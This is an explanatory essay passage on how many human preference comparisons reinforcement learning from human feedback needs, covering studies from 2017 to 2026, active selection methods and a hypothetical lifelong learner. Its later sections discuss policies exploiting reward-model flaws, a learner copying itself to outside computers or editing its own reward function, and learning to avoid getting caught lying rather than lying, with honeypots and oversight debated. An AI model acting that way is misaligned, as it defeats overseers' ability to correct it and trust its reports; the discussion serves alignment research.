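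*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* offers a reason why newly collected prompts failed to help in the reinforcement learning stage. On about 90% of them, the reward model already scored the policy's responses above reference answers meant to be the best available. Either the policy had learned to handle these prompts by training on others, or it had found responses that exploited flaws in the reward model. The first explanation would be good evidence that broader behaviour requires few extra comparisons, while the second would be evidence against this. The researchers responded by favouring prompts with low scores, partly because these are harder to exploit.

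A new, well-defined behaviour does seem to need its own labels. To improve obedience to exact constraints, such as a required format, *Tulu 3* added nearly 20,000 pairs to its general mixture. In each pair, the worse response answered an altered version of the instructions. The addition significantly raised the score on a test of such constraints and barely affected the average over other tests. A second set of about 26,000 pairs, made from different prompts and checked by a program, raised the constraint score by only one point. The general mixture hadn't already taught the skill, but the number of new pairs poorly predicted how much they would improve it.

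#### The missing experiment

The 2026 scaling study by Aouad and colleagues doesn't separate breadth from quantity either, because they added comparisons by adding prompts. About a third of their training prompts were about programming and 8% were about mathematics, and the test prompts had a similar mix. The first few dozen training prompts therefore probably covered most of the broad subjects, and later prompts added detail.

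A direct test would compare reward models trained on two datasets of, say, 20,000 human-judged pairs each. In the first, every prompt would ask for a summary. In the second, 2,000 prompts would ask for a summary and the rest would cover nine other kinds of request. If comparisons on other tasks don't help a model judge summaries, the second model should do no better on them than one trained on the 2,000 summary pairs alone. If they help almost as much as summary comparisons do, it should do nearly as well as the first. None of the experiments above does this, with human or machine labels. NVIDIA's tests on parts of HelpSteer3-Preference come closest, but the parts differ in size and in who labelled them.

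### What changed along with breadth between 2017 and 2023

The historical series can't stand in for that experiment, because breadth was only one of many things that changed.

| | Robot task, 2017 | Llama 2, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 700 | 1,418,091 |
| Behaviour | One movement | General chat, plus safety |
| Reward model | Two layers of 64 units, untrained | Up to 70 billion parameters, starting from a chat model |
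| Labellers | Contractors with a sentence or two of instructions | A vendor's annotators, who also wrote the prompts |
| What they judged | Clips of one or two seconds | Responses averaging 234 tokens |
| Standard of quality | Close to ordinary reinforcement learning | Good enough to replace ChatGPT |
| Cost of the labels | About $5 | $8 million to $25 million (outside estimate) |

Some of these changes lower the number of comparisons and others raise it. A pretrained reward model requires fewer labels per feature, which would hide some of the increase due to broader behaviour. Noisier judgements of longer texts, a higher standard and a bigger budget all raise the number even if behaviour is no broader.

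Llama 2 had about 2,000 times as many comparisons as a robot task. Under the formula of Zhu and colleagues, how much of that difference greater breadth could explain depends on how much less error Meta wanted. If it wanted a tenth of the error, that alone would account for a factor of 100, and breadth for at most 20. If it wanted a third of the error, that would account for a factor of 9, and breadth for up to 225. The published figures give no reason to prefer either estimate, and both ignore the effect of pretraining.

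Among language models, the number of comparisons doesn't rise steadily with the breadth of behaviour. OpenAI used six times as many comparisons for summarising Reddit posts as HelpSteer2 has pairs across its 1,000 topics. The totals for Anthropic's and Meta's general assistants differ by a factor of nearly nine.

The series shows that about 33,000 rankings, on top of GPT-3's pretraining and some 13,000 prompts with example answers, were enough to produce an assistant that labellers preferred to GPT-3 across ten kinds of request. That figure is an upper limit on the rankings needed for that breadth and standard, in a model whose pretraining had already covered most of what customers asked about.

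## How the timing and choice of comparisons change the number needed

A reward model can learn very different amounts from two datasets that cover the same task with the same number of comparisons. Training changes what the policy does, so comparisons of its early behaviour may not help much later. The choice of pairs also matters, because people's answers to many pairs are predictable or irrelevant. In a simulated experiment from 2026, a learner that picked its own pairs and updated after every 64 comparisons needed less than a tenth as many comparisons as one trained on a dataset gathered in advance.

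### Why comparisons go stale

A reward model learns from samples of the policy's behaviour at the time of labelling. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more common, and before long the policy does things that hardly appear in the labelled data. The reward model has to extrapolate to score them, and its errors don't average out, because the policy moves towards whatever it scores too highly.

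Christiano and colleagues tested this in 2017 by gathering all the labels at the start of training instead of throughout. They used simulated labels to rule out human error, but the results were still poor. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. This is probably because an untrained agent misses most balls and rarely wins a point, so clips of its play contain plenty of evidence that missing is bad but very little about the value of winning a point.

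The main experiments in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" collected 175 of the 700 labels for each robot task, and 500 of the 5,500 for each Atari game, on clips from an untrained policy. Labelling then slowed during training, with the rate roughly halving each time the number of timesteps doubled. Half of the remaining 5,000 Atari labels therefore arrived in less than the first quarter of the run. Early labels provide a usable reward model before the policy learns behaviour that is hard to reverse, and later ones cover situations it has only just reached.

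Old labels can also reduce the influence of new ones, so the Atari reward model kept only the latest 3,000. By the end of a run, it had dropped 2,500 labels, or 45% of the published count. Those labels had helped the policy early in training, but a learner that started out competent might not have needed them.

### Which pairs are worth asking about

Under the Bradley–Terry model, statisticians can calculate how much a comparison is likely to reveal. Suppose the reward depends on a single feature φ with an unknown weight. The information that one comparison of A and B carries about the weight is

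p(1 − p)(φ_A − φ_B)²

where p is the chance that a person prefers A. For a given difference in the feature, an even contest (p = 0.5) carries about 25 times as much information as one that A wins 99% of the time. But a pair of identical responses is also an even contest, and it carries none, because φ_A − φ_B is zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) treats the collection of comparisons as an experiment to design on this basis, choosing each pair to add as much information as possible within a limited labelling budget. The same reasoning extends to people, since some annotators' answers are more informative than others'.

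A neural network has no short list of fixed features, so engineers usually estimate how informative a comparison would be by training several reward models and looking for pairs of responses on which their predictions differ. If four models each give response A a 50% chance of being preferred, their predictions agree, and another label would probably change little. If two give A 90% and two give it 10%, the average is also 50%, but a label can show which two models are closer to the truth.

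Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the labels. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and showed people the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. This had mixed results in ablations and did worse than choosing pairs at random on some tasks. They call the method a crude approximation, and three models give only a rough measure of disagreement. The models' predictions can also differ on strange clips that have little to do with good play or, as Hejna and Sadigh found, on clips that look identical to a person. Christiano and colleagues write that the choice would ideally depend on the expected value of the information, which also takes into account whether the answer would change what the learner does.

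Another of the 2017 ablations replaced the comparisons with the true total reward of each clip. On the robot tasks, the learner did much better with comparisons, even though a number appears to contain more information, because the rewards varied so much in size that they were hard to predict. In Atari, where the researchers reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither form of feedback was consistently better.

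### Weekly updates at Anthropic and Meta

Language-model developers have mostly dealt with stale labels by collecting comparisons in rounds. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues noticed that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a shortage of very good responses in the data. They had workers compare responses from the best policies available, added these comparisons to the existing ones, trained new reward models and policies on the mixture, and repeated this roughly every week. RLHF tends to make a policy's responses less varied, so the researchers collected comparisons on several versions at once.

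Workers clearly preferred the resulting assistant to one trained without the 22,000 comparisons from these updates. But the newer assistant was also trained on about 20% more data with better settings, so the researchers ran a controlled experiment. They trained two policies with the same settings, each using about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons. For one policy, all the comparisons involved responses from Anthropic's initial model. For the other, about 15,000 each came from the initial model, rejection sampling and models already trained with RLHF. Workers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

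This is good evidence from human labels that better-timed comparisons can be more useful. It doesn't show how much more useful, because Bai and colleagues don't report how many comparisons from the initial model would have matched the mixture. Only a third of the mixture came from RLHF models, so some of the gain may be due to rejection sampling, which improves the responses without retraining the policy. The researchers also warn that their workers probably got better as the project went on, so the newer labels may have been more accurate. Even with weekly updates, the improvement that the reward models predicted didn't match workers' preferences during training.

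Llama 2's weekly batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 as Meta added annotators and they became faster. Meta's reward models scored the third of the five chat versions above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety, but these scores may be biased because Meta had trained the policy to increase them. When GPT-4 judged the responses instead, the final version had a smaller lead but was still preferred more than 60% of the time. When human raters compared the 70-billion-parameter model with ChatGPT on helpfulness, it won 36% of the comparisons and tied 31.5%.

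To check whether its policy was learning to exploit its reward models, Meta also scored the policy with a separate reward model trained on varied public data, and saw no sign that the two sets of scores were diverging. It suggested that the repeated updates might be the reason, but it didn't train a version on the same number of comparisons gathered all at once. Meta also used the later batches to teach the model new skills, asking annotators to start with fairly simple prompts and move on to harder ones. The published figures therefore can't show how many of the 1.4 million comparisons were used to keep the reward models current with the policy and how many to extend what the policy could do.

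Fresh material alone wasn't enough either. Up to the third version, Meta fine-tuned each policy only on responses drawn from the one before, and the third version became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta fixed this by bringing back the best responses from all earlier versions. It also kept the old comparisons, whereas old comparisons for the Atari reward models were discarded. The 1,418,091 comparisons were spread over five successive policies, an average of about 284,000 each, although the later versions also benefited from comparisons made for the earlier ones.

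### Updating after every 64 choices

Weekly updates still leave the reward model up to a week out of date. Retraining more often improves results but costs more computing, because each round starts again from the original models. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a report from Google DeepMind, avoid that cost by adjusting the same reward model and policy a little after every 64 choices. They also choose which responses to compare. Their full method repeats this cycle:

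1. The policy writes sixteen responses to each of 64 prompts. Sixteen responses form 120 possible pairs.
2. One hundred small networks, called heads, predict the chance that one response in each pair would win. All the heads share the main body of the reward model, so they add well under 5% to its size. Each combines a trainable part with a fixed random part, which helps to keep their predictions different where there is little data.
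3. For each prompt, the algorithm selects the pair whose predicted chance varies most across the heads, and asks for a choice between the two responses.
4. The 64 choices update the main reward model and then each head.
5. The policy trains on the new scores. It learns from the pairs just judged and from the highest- and lowest-scoring of the sixteen responses, then practises on another 64 prompts without any new choices.

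In one of the paper's examples, the task is to decide whether a remark about the water in vegetables is positive or negative. The heads varied least on the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", where a choice would provide almost no information. They varied most on "positive" and "Neutral.", which are different answers.

Earlier methods that updated continuously tended to collapse after a while, with performance falling sharply. Engineers could go back to a version saved before the collapse or train more slowly, but both gave worse results in these experiments. Asghari and colleagues instead add a small positive number, ε, to the signal that tells the policy how strongly to reinforce a response:

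signal for Y = P(Y preferred to Y′) − ½ + ε

The paper calls ε an affirmative nudge. Suppose the reward model gives Y a 70% chance of beating Y′. Without the nudge, the signals are +0.20 for Y and −0.20 for Y′. Adding an ε of 0.05, a value chosen here for illustration, changes them to +0.25 and −0.15. The policy still shifts towards Y, but the push towards Y is now stronger than the push away from Y′. The paper shows that the nudge prevents the collapse but doesn't fully explain why. One possible reason is that making a response less likely can shift probability to text nobody would want, while the nudge keeps the policy closer to responses it already writes.

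#### What the experiment found

The policy was a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's family of open language models. It had already been trained on example answers but not on comparisons. The researchers used 200,000 training prompts on subjects including writing, coding, mathematics and science, with one choice per prompt. They measured success by how often the trained policy's answers would beat the original model's on 1,000 other prompts.

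They compared four methods:

- **Offline:** the original policy writes every response, and the reward model and policy train afterwards.
- **Periodic:** the current policy writes the responses, and both models train again from their starting points after every 400 batches, or 25,600 choices.
- **Online:** both models update after each batch of 64, on pairs picked at random from the sixteen responses.
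- **Information-directed:** the online method with pairs selected by the heads.

All three alternatives did much better than offline training, and the information-directed method did best. It needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the offline method at 200,000. Better timing and better selection both contributed to this tenfold reduction. At 2.3 minutes per comparison, as in the estimate of hours for Llama 2, the work would take about 770 hours instead of 7,700.

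### Would a million choices match a billion?

Asghari and colleagues project that the saving would grow with more data, until 1 million choices with their method matched 1 billion offline, a thousandfold gain. They fit the win rate w after n choices with

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

When n equals a, the win rate is 50%. As n grows, it approaches 100% at a speed set by b. Each method has its own a and b. Setting the two curves equal gives the number of offline choices that would match a given number of active ones:

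n_offline = a_offline × (n_active / a_active)^(b_active / b_offline)

The thousandfold gain depends mainly on the ratio of the two b values. Active choices increase 50-fold, from 20,000 to 1 million, while offline choices increase 5,000-fold, from 200,000 to 1 billion. The ratio must therefore be about 2.18, since 50^2.18 is about 5,000. The table starts from the measured match, taken as exactly tenfold, and shows what other ratios would imply.

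| b_active / b_offline | Offline choices that match 1 million active ones | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million | 10 times |
| 1.5 | 71 million | 71 times |
| 2 | 500 million | 500 times |
| 2.18 | 1 billion | 1,000 times |
| 2.5 | 3.5 billion | 3,500 times |

A modest error in the fitted ratio could therefore change the projected gain by a factor of ten. The researchers had only 200,000 training prompts with one choice each, so the projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the data. The formula also assumes that both methods would eventually reach a 100% win rate, but Hou and colleagues found that policies can stop improving on many tasks during training. If the offline method levelled off at an 80% win rate, no number of offline choices would match an active learner that reached 85%, and the thousandfold figure would be meaningless.

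When quality improves slowly with more labels, a large saving in labels can also correspond to a fairly small difference in quality. If b_offline were 0.1, for example, cutting the share of contests the policy loses by a tenth would take 2.9 times as many offline choices, and halving it would take about 1,000 times as many.

#### A simulated judge

A reward model, not a person, chose between the responses. It was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger Google model, and had itself learned from human feedback. It scored both responses, converted the difference into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula, and chose at random according to that probability. Asghari and colleagues argue that its preferences are far more complex than those a 9-billion-parameter model would produce, so the results are more likely to carry over to people.

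The simulator adds noise, but the noise follows the same formula that the policy's reward model assumes. Like the single judge in Aouad and colleagues' experiment, the simulator can't represent people who want different things or share a bad habit. It also judged the final contests, so if it has an odd preference, a policy that learns that preference quickly will look efficient whether or not people would like the result. The tenfold gain is therefore strong evidence of how fast the method learns one fixed standard, but weaker evidence of how many human comparisons it would save.

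People could probably label comparisons fast enough to keep up with training. At 2.3 minutes per choice, 64 labellers would make 20,000 choices in about 12 hours, plus computing time. Ziegler and colleagues found in 2019 that quality control is harder when labels go straight into training. Using 20,000 labels instead of 200,000 also leaves fewer good labels to outweigh the bad ones.

The offline baseline is also less efficient than the methods Anthropic and Meta used, which updated the policy during collection, much as the periodic method does. Compared with those methods, the reduction in data would probably be less than tenfold. The result may be difficult to reproduce because the paper deliberately omits some details. The researchers also developed all four methods by trial and error, so the comparison depends on how well they tuned each one.

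### Other active methods and the theory behind them

According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier work on active selection for language models reported needing 2 to 5 times fewer comparisons, on a much narrower range of prompts. Some of that work improved only the reward model and left the policy fixed. The larger gain in 2026 may come from combining frequent policy updates with active selection, but the results can't be compared directly because the studies used different prompts, models and baselines.

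Researchers are still working out which selection rule is best. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares several rules within the same data-collection pipeline. Some are rules of thumb, while others come from research on duelling bandits, problems in which a learner has to find the best option through pairwise contests. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proposes a rule with a guaranteed limit on the number of labels needed, and the limit is lower for easier problems. Its authors believe this is the first such guarantee for active preference learning.

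Theory also shows that a plausible rule can fail badly. Many exploration methods use optimism, which means treating an uncertain option as if it were as good as the evidence allows. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) constructs an example with one good response, worth 1, and two bad ones, worth 0. VPO, the algorithm it examines, draws both responses in each comparison from its current policy and measures its uncertainty against a fixed benchmark, which in this example is mostly the good response.

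The initial policy picks all three responses equally often, so there is a 4/9 chance that the first comparison includes only bad ones. That comparison gives VPO no information about how the bad responses compare with the good one, and optimism makes it favour the bad ones. It then keeps comparing them with each other, which doesn't resolve the uncertainty. With a probability of at least 16%, the policy stays far below the best one for up to ½e^(R/β) comparisons, where R is the highest possible reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty. That is about 11,000 comparisons if R/β is 10, and about 243 million if it is 20.

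Comparing each new response with one from a fixed reference policy doesn't solve the problem if the reference is poor, because the new response nearly always wins and the p(1 − p) term in the information formula is close to zero. Li and Yan instead compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, so the standard rises as the learner improves. Meta similarly drew responses from both its new and previous models, but did so to check for regressions and increase variety.

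Li and Yan prove that, with their method, the average shortfall from the best policy shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(β+2)), where T is the number of comparisons. With the weak penalties used for InstructGPT, β is about 0.01 or 0.02, so halving the shortfall takes about four times as many comparisons. Zhu and colleagues found the same rate for estimating reward weights from a fixed dataset. The theory therefore supports exploring carefully to avoid disastrous waste, but it gives no reason to expect a thousandfold gain. It also leaves out prompts, and its bound grows with at least the square of the number of possible responses, so it is far too loose to predict how many labels a language model needs.

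The DeepMind method avoids one of VPO's flaws because it measures uncertainty for each pair directly. But both responses still come from the current policy, so it can't collect feedback on a good response that the policy never writes. It also takes the prompts as given, and Asghari and colleagues leave prompt selection to future work. Choosing the prompts as well might save many more labels. On UltraFeedback, a well-chosen tenth of the prompts produced a better policy than the full set.

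A fixed dataset can still be efficient if it already covers what the learner will need. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that offline methods depend on having diverse and informative comparisons from the start, which are often hard to get. They should be easier to get for a chat model that starts close to its final behaviour than for a robot that starts by moving at random.

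### Collection methods behind the published counts

| Project | Comparisons or choices | When they came in | Which samples people saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | 5,500 per game | Throughout training, at a falling rate | Pairs on which three reward models disagreed |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | Up to 60,000 per run | Mostly throughout training | Four from the model |
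| Stiennon and colleagues | 64,832 | In large batches | Pairs from several models and human writers |
| Bai and colleagues | 162,000 | A fixed set, then weekly updates | Pairs from successive models |
| Meta, Llama 2 | 1,418,091 | In 14 weekly batches | Pairs from two variants of the model |
| Asghari and colleagues | Under 20,000, to match 200,000 offline | Every 64 choices | None (a simulator judged the most uncertain pairs) |

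In the DeepMind experiment, the number of choices needed varied by a factor of more than ten depending on the collection method, with the same task, starting policy and judge. That is larger than the ninefold gap between Anthropic's and Meta's totals, but collection method doesn't necessarily explain that gap, because both companies refreshed their data as the policy changed. It also can't easily explain why Llama 2 had 2,000 times as many comparisons as a robot task, since both projects collected labels during training.

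The 2017 researchers also had a stronger reason to get the most from each label, because a low label count was one of the results they wanted. Meta picked pairs for variety and kept the ones that annotators could barely tell apart. A developer who selected pairs more carefully might have steered the same model with far fewer than 1.4 million comparisons. Even a tenfold difference between two published counts could come from how the developers collected the data, so it is weak evidence that one task needs more feedback than the other, unless the developers used similar methods.

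## What the counts imply for a learner that keeps learning for years

The 2017 robots stopped learning after a fixed number of timesteps, and Llama 2 stopped after five versions. A lifelong learner would keep learning from its own experience for as long as people used it, so there would be no natural point to stop giving it feedback. Nobody has published a count for such a system, so any estimate has to be extrapolated from robots, games and chatbots.

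### Where the learner gets its abilities

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Steven Byrnes describes a learner of this kind. He expects future AI to be "brain-like AGI", a system that invents technologies and carries out long projects using the same sort of algorithms as the human brain. Nobody has built one. He thinks it would be more like MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games and Atari by reinforcement learning, than like a language model. It would plan with its own model of the world, and its weights would keep changing as it worked.

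Byrnes contrasts language models with brain-like AGI by asking why each would produce some clever output. For a language model, he says 99% of the answer is "because humans would write that in similar circumstances". For brain-like AGI, he says the output was part of a plan that the system favours because of its current and past rewards.

In his made-up example, a model's chance of writing a difficult mathematical proof correctly might be 10^−50 before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after RLHF, and 30% after further reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check. Pretraining therefore raises the log-probability by about 108 nats, RLHF by 2.3 and the last stage by 3.4. The figures are guesses, but they illustrate why he calls RLHF a gentle thumb on the scale. It makes some existing patterns of behaviour more likely than others, whereas in brain-like AGI the rewards would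 have to build the behaviour from nothing.

Such a learner would also have two learned layers, a reward model and a value function, between people's choices and its plans. In *The technical alignment problem* (2022), part of an introductory series on brain-like AGI, the reward function plays the role of innate drives such as hunger and pain. A separate value function, learned over a lifetime of actual rewards, estimates how good a plan will turn out to be. If engineers used a reward model fitted to people's comparisons as the reward function, its scores would train the value function, which would help select plans.

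Byrnes himself thinks this would fail, for reasons that have little to do with the number of comparisons. Estimating the number is still useful, because if people could easily supply that many comparisons, the disagreement would be about something other than the amount of feedback.

### Three ways to spend labels over 30 years

Suppose the learner is active for 16 hours a day for 30 years, or about 631 million seconds, and people compare 1% of that experience in pairs of 1.5-second clips. Each comparison covers 3 seconds, so they make about 2.1 million comparisons. At 4 seconds each, this takes about 2,300 hours, or 13 minutes a day. The count is 1.5 times Llama 2's, but the work is less than a twentieth of the estimate for Llama 2. If the share stays at 1%, the total grows by about 70,000 comparisons a year.

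Christiano and colleagues didn't label a constant share. After an initial batch, they reduced the labelling rate roughly in proportion to c/(T + c), where T is the amount of experience so far and c is 2 million frames for robots or 5 million for Atari. Adding up a rate of this form gives a logarithm. For the Atari runs, with 500 labels at the start and 5,000 more over 50 million timesteps, the total is roughly

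labels = 500 + 2,085 × log(1 + T / 5,000,000)

Each doubling of experience eventually adds about 1,445 labels. At 15 timesteps a second, 30 years is 9.5 billion timesteps, for which the formula gives only 16,200 labels. That is 189 times as much experience as an Atari agent has, but three times as many labels.

A developer could instead label only new kinds of situation, so the number of comparisons needed would depend on how often new kinds arise. Suppose each new kind takes 700 comparisons, as a robot task did in 2017, and one arises every week. If new kinds then become rarer, so that their total grows with the square root of time, the number of comparisons needed over 30 years is less than a fifth of what it would be if one kept arising every week.

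| Labelling schedule | After 1 year | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of experience, in 1.5-second clips | 70,000 | 701,000 | 2,104,000 |
| 2017 Atari schedule, extended | 9,200 | 13,900 | 16,200 |
| 700 labels per new kind, one kind a week | 36,500 | 365,000 | 1,096,000 |
| 700 labels per new kind, slowing novelty | 36,500 | 115,500 | 200,000 |

The Atari schedule needs so few labels because it assumes that the learner encounters fewer new things over time. That is reasonable for Pong, where the rules never change. But under this schedule, a learner that took up a new kind of work in year 20 would receive only about two labels in the first week of that work. The Atari reward model also kept only the latest 3,000 labels, which by year 30 would stretch back to year 7.

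Labelling whatever is new looks like the most sensible schedule, but it requires someone to notice what is new. Byrnes argues that a learner of this kind changes from the inside, as it comes up with new options and new ways of thinking about its surroundings. An office may look the same in year 10 as in year 1, even though the learner has since worked out how to get round the accounting software. Disagreement between several reward models might flag an unfamiliar scene for labelling, but it wouldn't necessarily flag a familiar scene in which the learner now has different plans.

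### What short clips leave out

Christiano and colleagues told contractors to judge only events they could see in the clip and, for Atari, to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. This suits a game in which shooting a ship is good whenever it happens. But a 1.5-second clip of a learner typing doesn't show whether the project it has been working on for three days is sensible or fraudulent.

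Longer clips solve this but take much more time to watch. The table divides the same 1% of 30 years into longer clips and gives the time needed to watch 700 pairs at normal speed.

| Length of each clip | Comparisons from 1% of 30 years | Viewing time for 700 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 2,104,000 | 35 minutes |
| 1 minute | 52,600 | 23 hours |
| 1 hour | 877 | 1,400 hours |
| Three 16-hour days | 18 | 67,200 hours |

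The same footage can yield 2.1 million comparisons or 18, depending on the length of the clips compared. Teaching one thing with 700 comparisons of three-day plans would require more hours of viewing than the estimated 54,000 hours of work behind Llama 2, and would take up 38% of the learner's 30 years.

People may not need to see whole plans, because reinforcement learning can work out which earlier steps led to a good result. If people prefer clips of a finished kitchen to clips of a half-built one, those preferences reward plans that take days to finish a kitchen. But the comparisons give little information about how the kitchen was built. If the learner does something terrible for five seconds, once in 30 years, a 1% sample of its behavior has about a 1% chance of including it.

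Byrnes points out that when a system learns continuously, most mistakes correct themselves, because each action brings a reward that updates the value function. The main exceptions are irreversible acts, such as sending a copy of itself to outside computers or editing its own reward function, and things the learner deliberately avoids trying. An update after an irreversible act comes too late to prevent it, however many labels people provide.

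Summaries would cut the viewing time. At ten minutes per three-day plan, 700 comparisons of two plans each would take about 233 hours. But the person would then be judging the summary, and would need to know enough to tell whether it left out anything important. Byrnes makes a related objection to having one AI spot-check 0.1% of another's decisions. If the second AI has spent six months planning a start-up, every decision depends on what it has learned in that time, so a supervisor looking at one decision in isolation can't tell whether it is good. Checking even 0.1% of the decisions would be hardly easier than redoing the whole project. His argument is about AI supervisors, but it applies at least as well to a person comparing two clips.

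Engineers could avoid the problem by rewarding only short-term goals, such as improving someone's fitness over the next hour. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes accepts that this might remove much of the motive for dangerous plans, but objects that it would also remove the ability to make good long-term plans, which is much of the reason for building such a learner.

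### How far a given number of comparisons can move the learner

Under the scaling law of Aouad and colleagues, the gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. The useful KL budget therefore rises only as fast as log M.

A logarithm rises by 1 when the number inside it is multiplied by e, so each further nat of useful movement takes about 2.7 times as many comparisons. Starting from Llama 2's 1.4 million:

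- one more nat takes 3.9 million comparisons;
- five more take 210 million;
- ten more take 31 billion.

Doubling the gain means quadrupling K, which raises M to its fourth power. A developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion.

By this measure, decades of labelling add very little. Labelling a constant share of experience would raise the useful K by 3.4 nats between year 1 and year 30, and the extended Atari schedule would raise it by 0.6. By comparison, a learner without pretraining in Byrnes's invented example has to move about 114 nats to write one proof reliably.

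Taken literally, though, the law would also imply that the robots of 2017 could not have learned to run from 700 comparisons, which they did. Its upper bound for 700 comparisons is about 7.2 nats, roughly equivalent to picking the best of 1,400 random behaviours, and the best of those would almost certainly not be a run.

They could do so because, under the law, the reward of each response is independent of the others, so comparing two responses gives no information about a third. For a robot that has to move right, comparing two clips helps score every other clip. A lifelong learner's situations would presumably be related too, though less simply.

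The law also assumes a single selection from a fixed starting policy, with the pairs chosen before anyone knows which responses are good. A learner that keeps learning can be retrained after each round of comparisons and start the next from its improved policy, much as animal breeders start each generation from the best of the last. One round of a million comparisons gives a gain of at most 5.4 standard deviations of reward. Splitting the same million into a hundred rounds of 10,000 would give at most 4.5 per round, or 445 in total, if behaviour varied as widely around the new average in each round as it did in the first. Real behaviour wouldn't stay that varied for long, and errors would carry over between rounds. Still, the gap between 5.4 and 445 shows how much the limit depends on selecting only once from a fixed policy, which a lifelong learner would not do. Aouad and colleagues leave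 adaptive collection, human preferences and policy training to future work.

The warning about overoptimization is the part most likely to apply to a learner that keeps learning for years. Engineers training a chatbot can limit overoptimization by stopping early or by using a KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point. Byrnes argues that neither would work for brain-like AGI, because it starts out useless and couldn't learn anything if it were kept close to that state.

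He also expects the two kinds of system to fail differently. A language model pushed too far against its reward model may print the word "bean" over and over, because its abilities don't come from RLHF. A system that gained its abilities through reinforcement learning would stay competent while it pursued whatever the faulty reward model scored highly. *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (Byrnes, 2025) extends the argument beyond brain-like designs to future language models, if their competence comes overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning.

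### Whether language-model counts are too low or too high

The strongest reason to think the language-model counts are too low is that the models had already learned human concepts from text. A learner that builds its model of the world from scratch has no labelled concepts. Engineers would have to find out which of its internal variables, if any, correspond to a person or to human values, a problem Byrnes calls ontology identification in the discussion of *We need a field of reward function design* (2025).

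How much more feedback this requires depends on what people are judging. Engineers could build the reward model on a pretrained network even if the policy had no pretraining. It would then learn to recognise rudeness or a broken vase from few labels, as today's reward models do. People might therefore still need fairly few comparisons to teach it about visible behaviour. Judging what the learner intends would be much harder, because nobody has named the variables that hold its intentions.

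Continued learning also requires feedback that a chatbot's count doesn't include. Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, then released the model. A lifelong learner would need labels for situations that didn't exist when it started, and more labels to correct the reward model wherever the policy had exploited a weakness.

A lifelong learner may need fewer comparisons than this. In DeepMind's simulation, collecting comparisons online and choosing the pairs well reduced the number needed tenfold, and a lifelong learner is online by definition. If the same reduction applied to the 30-year example, the learner would need 210,000 comparisons instead of 2.1 million. The number could fall further if lessons carry over between situations, since a learner that has been taught not to deceive customers may need little feedback to learn not to deceive suppliers.

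Machine labels would change the problem more than either, because a machine judge could in principle review every second of the learner's life, including plans that last for days. Human effort would then go into building and checking the judge. Byrnes doubts such a judge would stay reliable, because the judge would have to pick up the same new ideas and options as a more capable learner to follow what it was doing, and those could shift the judge's motivations too. He also thinks nobody yet knows how to make the first trustworthy judge.

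There is good evidence that a learner needs less feedback on ordinary visible behaviour, and collecting a few million judgments over 30 years looks feasible and perhaps more than enough. The number needed for long plans and hidden intentions could be almost anything, because the existing datasets contain so few examples of people judging them.

### Whether more comparisons would help at all

Byrnes's main objection to learned rewards would apply even if labels were free. He calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world. Both a game score and a reward model trained on comparisons fit this definition. He argues that under such a reward, a penalty for lying is indistinguishable from a penalty for getting caught lying, and a capable learner will end up avoiding only getting caught.

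Collecting more comparisons doesn't fix this. Suppose that in each of 1,000 comparisons, one of the two clips contains a lie that makes the outcome look better. Labellers spot the lie and choose the honest clip in 900 of them, but are fooled in the other 100 and choose the clip with the lie. If the reward model can detect a difference between the lies labellers catch and the lies they miss, it will learn to penalise the first kind and reward the second. With 10,000 comparisons and the same error rate, there are 1,000 mistaken labels, so the reward model learns this distinction more reliably and becomes a better model of what people notice.

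Developers could use some labels to penalise the learner when it gives in to staged temptations, known as honeypots. Byrnes thinks honeypots are worth using as a check but wouldn't remove the underlying motive. He compares the learner to a prisoner who has been caught and punished for several escape attempts. If a riot leaves the front door open and unguarded, the prisoner walks out, because punishment taught him which attempts fail but didn't stop him wanting to escape.

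Some views of oversight are more hopeful. Byrnes quotes Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 paper, who wrote in 2022 that he was most optimistic about reward functions that get smarter in parallel with the agent. Byrnes concedes that AI assistants might stop a similarly capable learner from drifting far into deception, but expects them to miss some of it. *Success without dignity*, an essay on how AI development might go well, suggests that moderate investment could make reinforcement highly accurate. It also suggests that pretraining could give an AI the concept of doing what its supervisor is hoping for, though this helps less with a learner that has no pretraining. Even a basic audit regime, it suggests, could make it hard for an AI of about human level to fool its supervisor.

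Good evidence supports the weaker version of Byrnes's objection. For example, the summary labellers rewarded copying, and the Pong contractors rewarded hitting the ball. More labels of the same kind would probably have reinforced those errors. His stronger claim, that a capable learner would pretend to cooperate while looking for chances to escape control, rests on a theoretical argument about a system that doesn't exist. He grants that the argument isn't conclusive, since reinforcement learning often fails to find the strategy with the highest reward.

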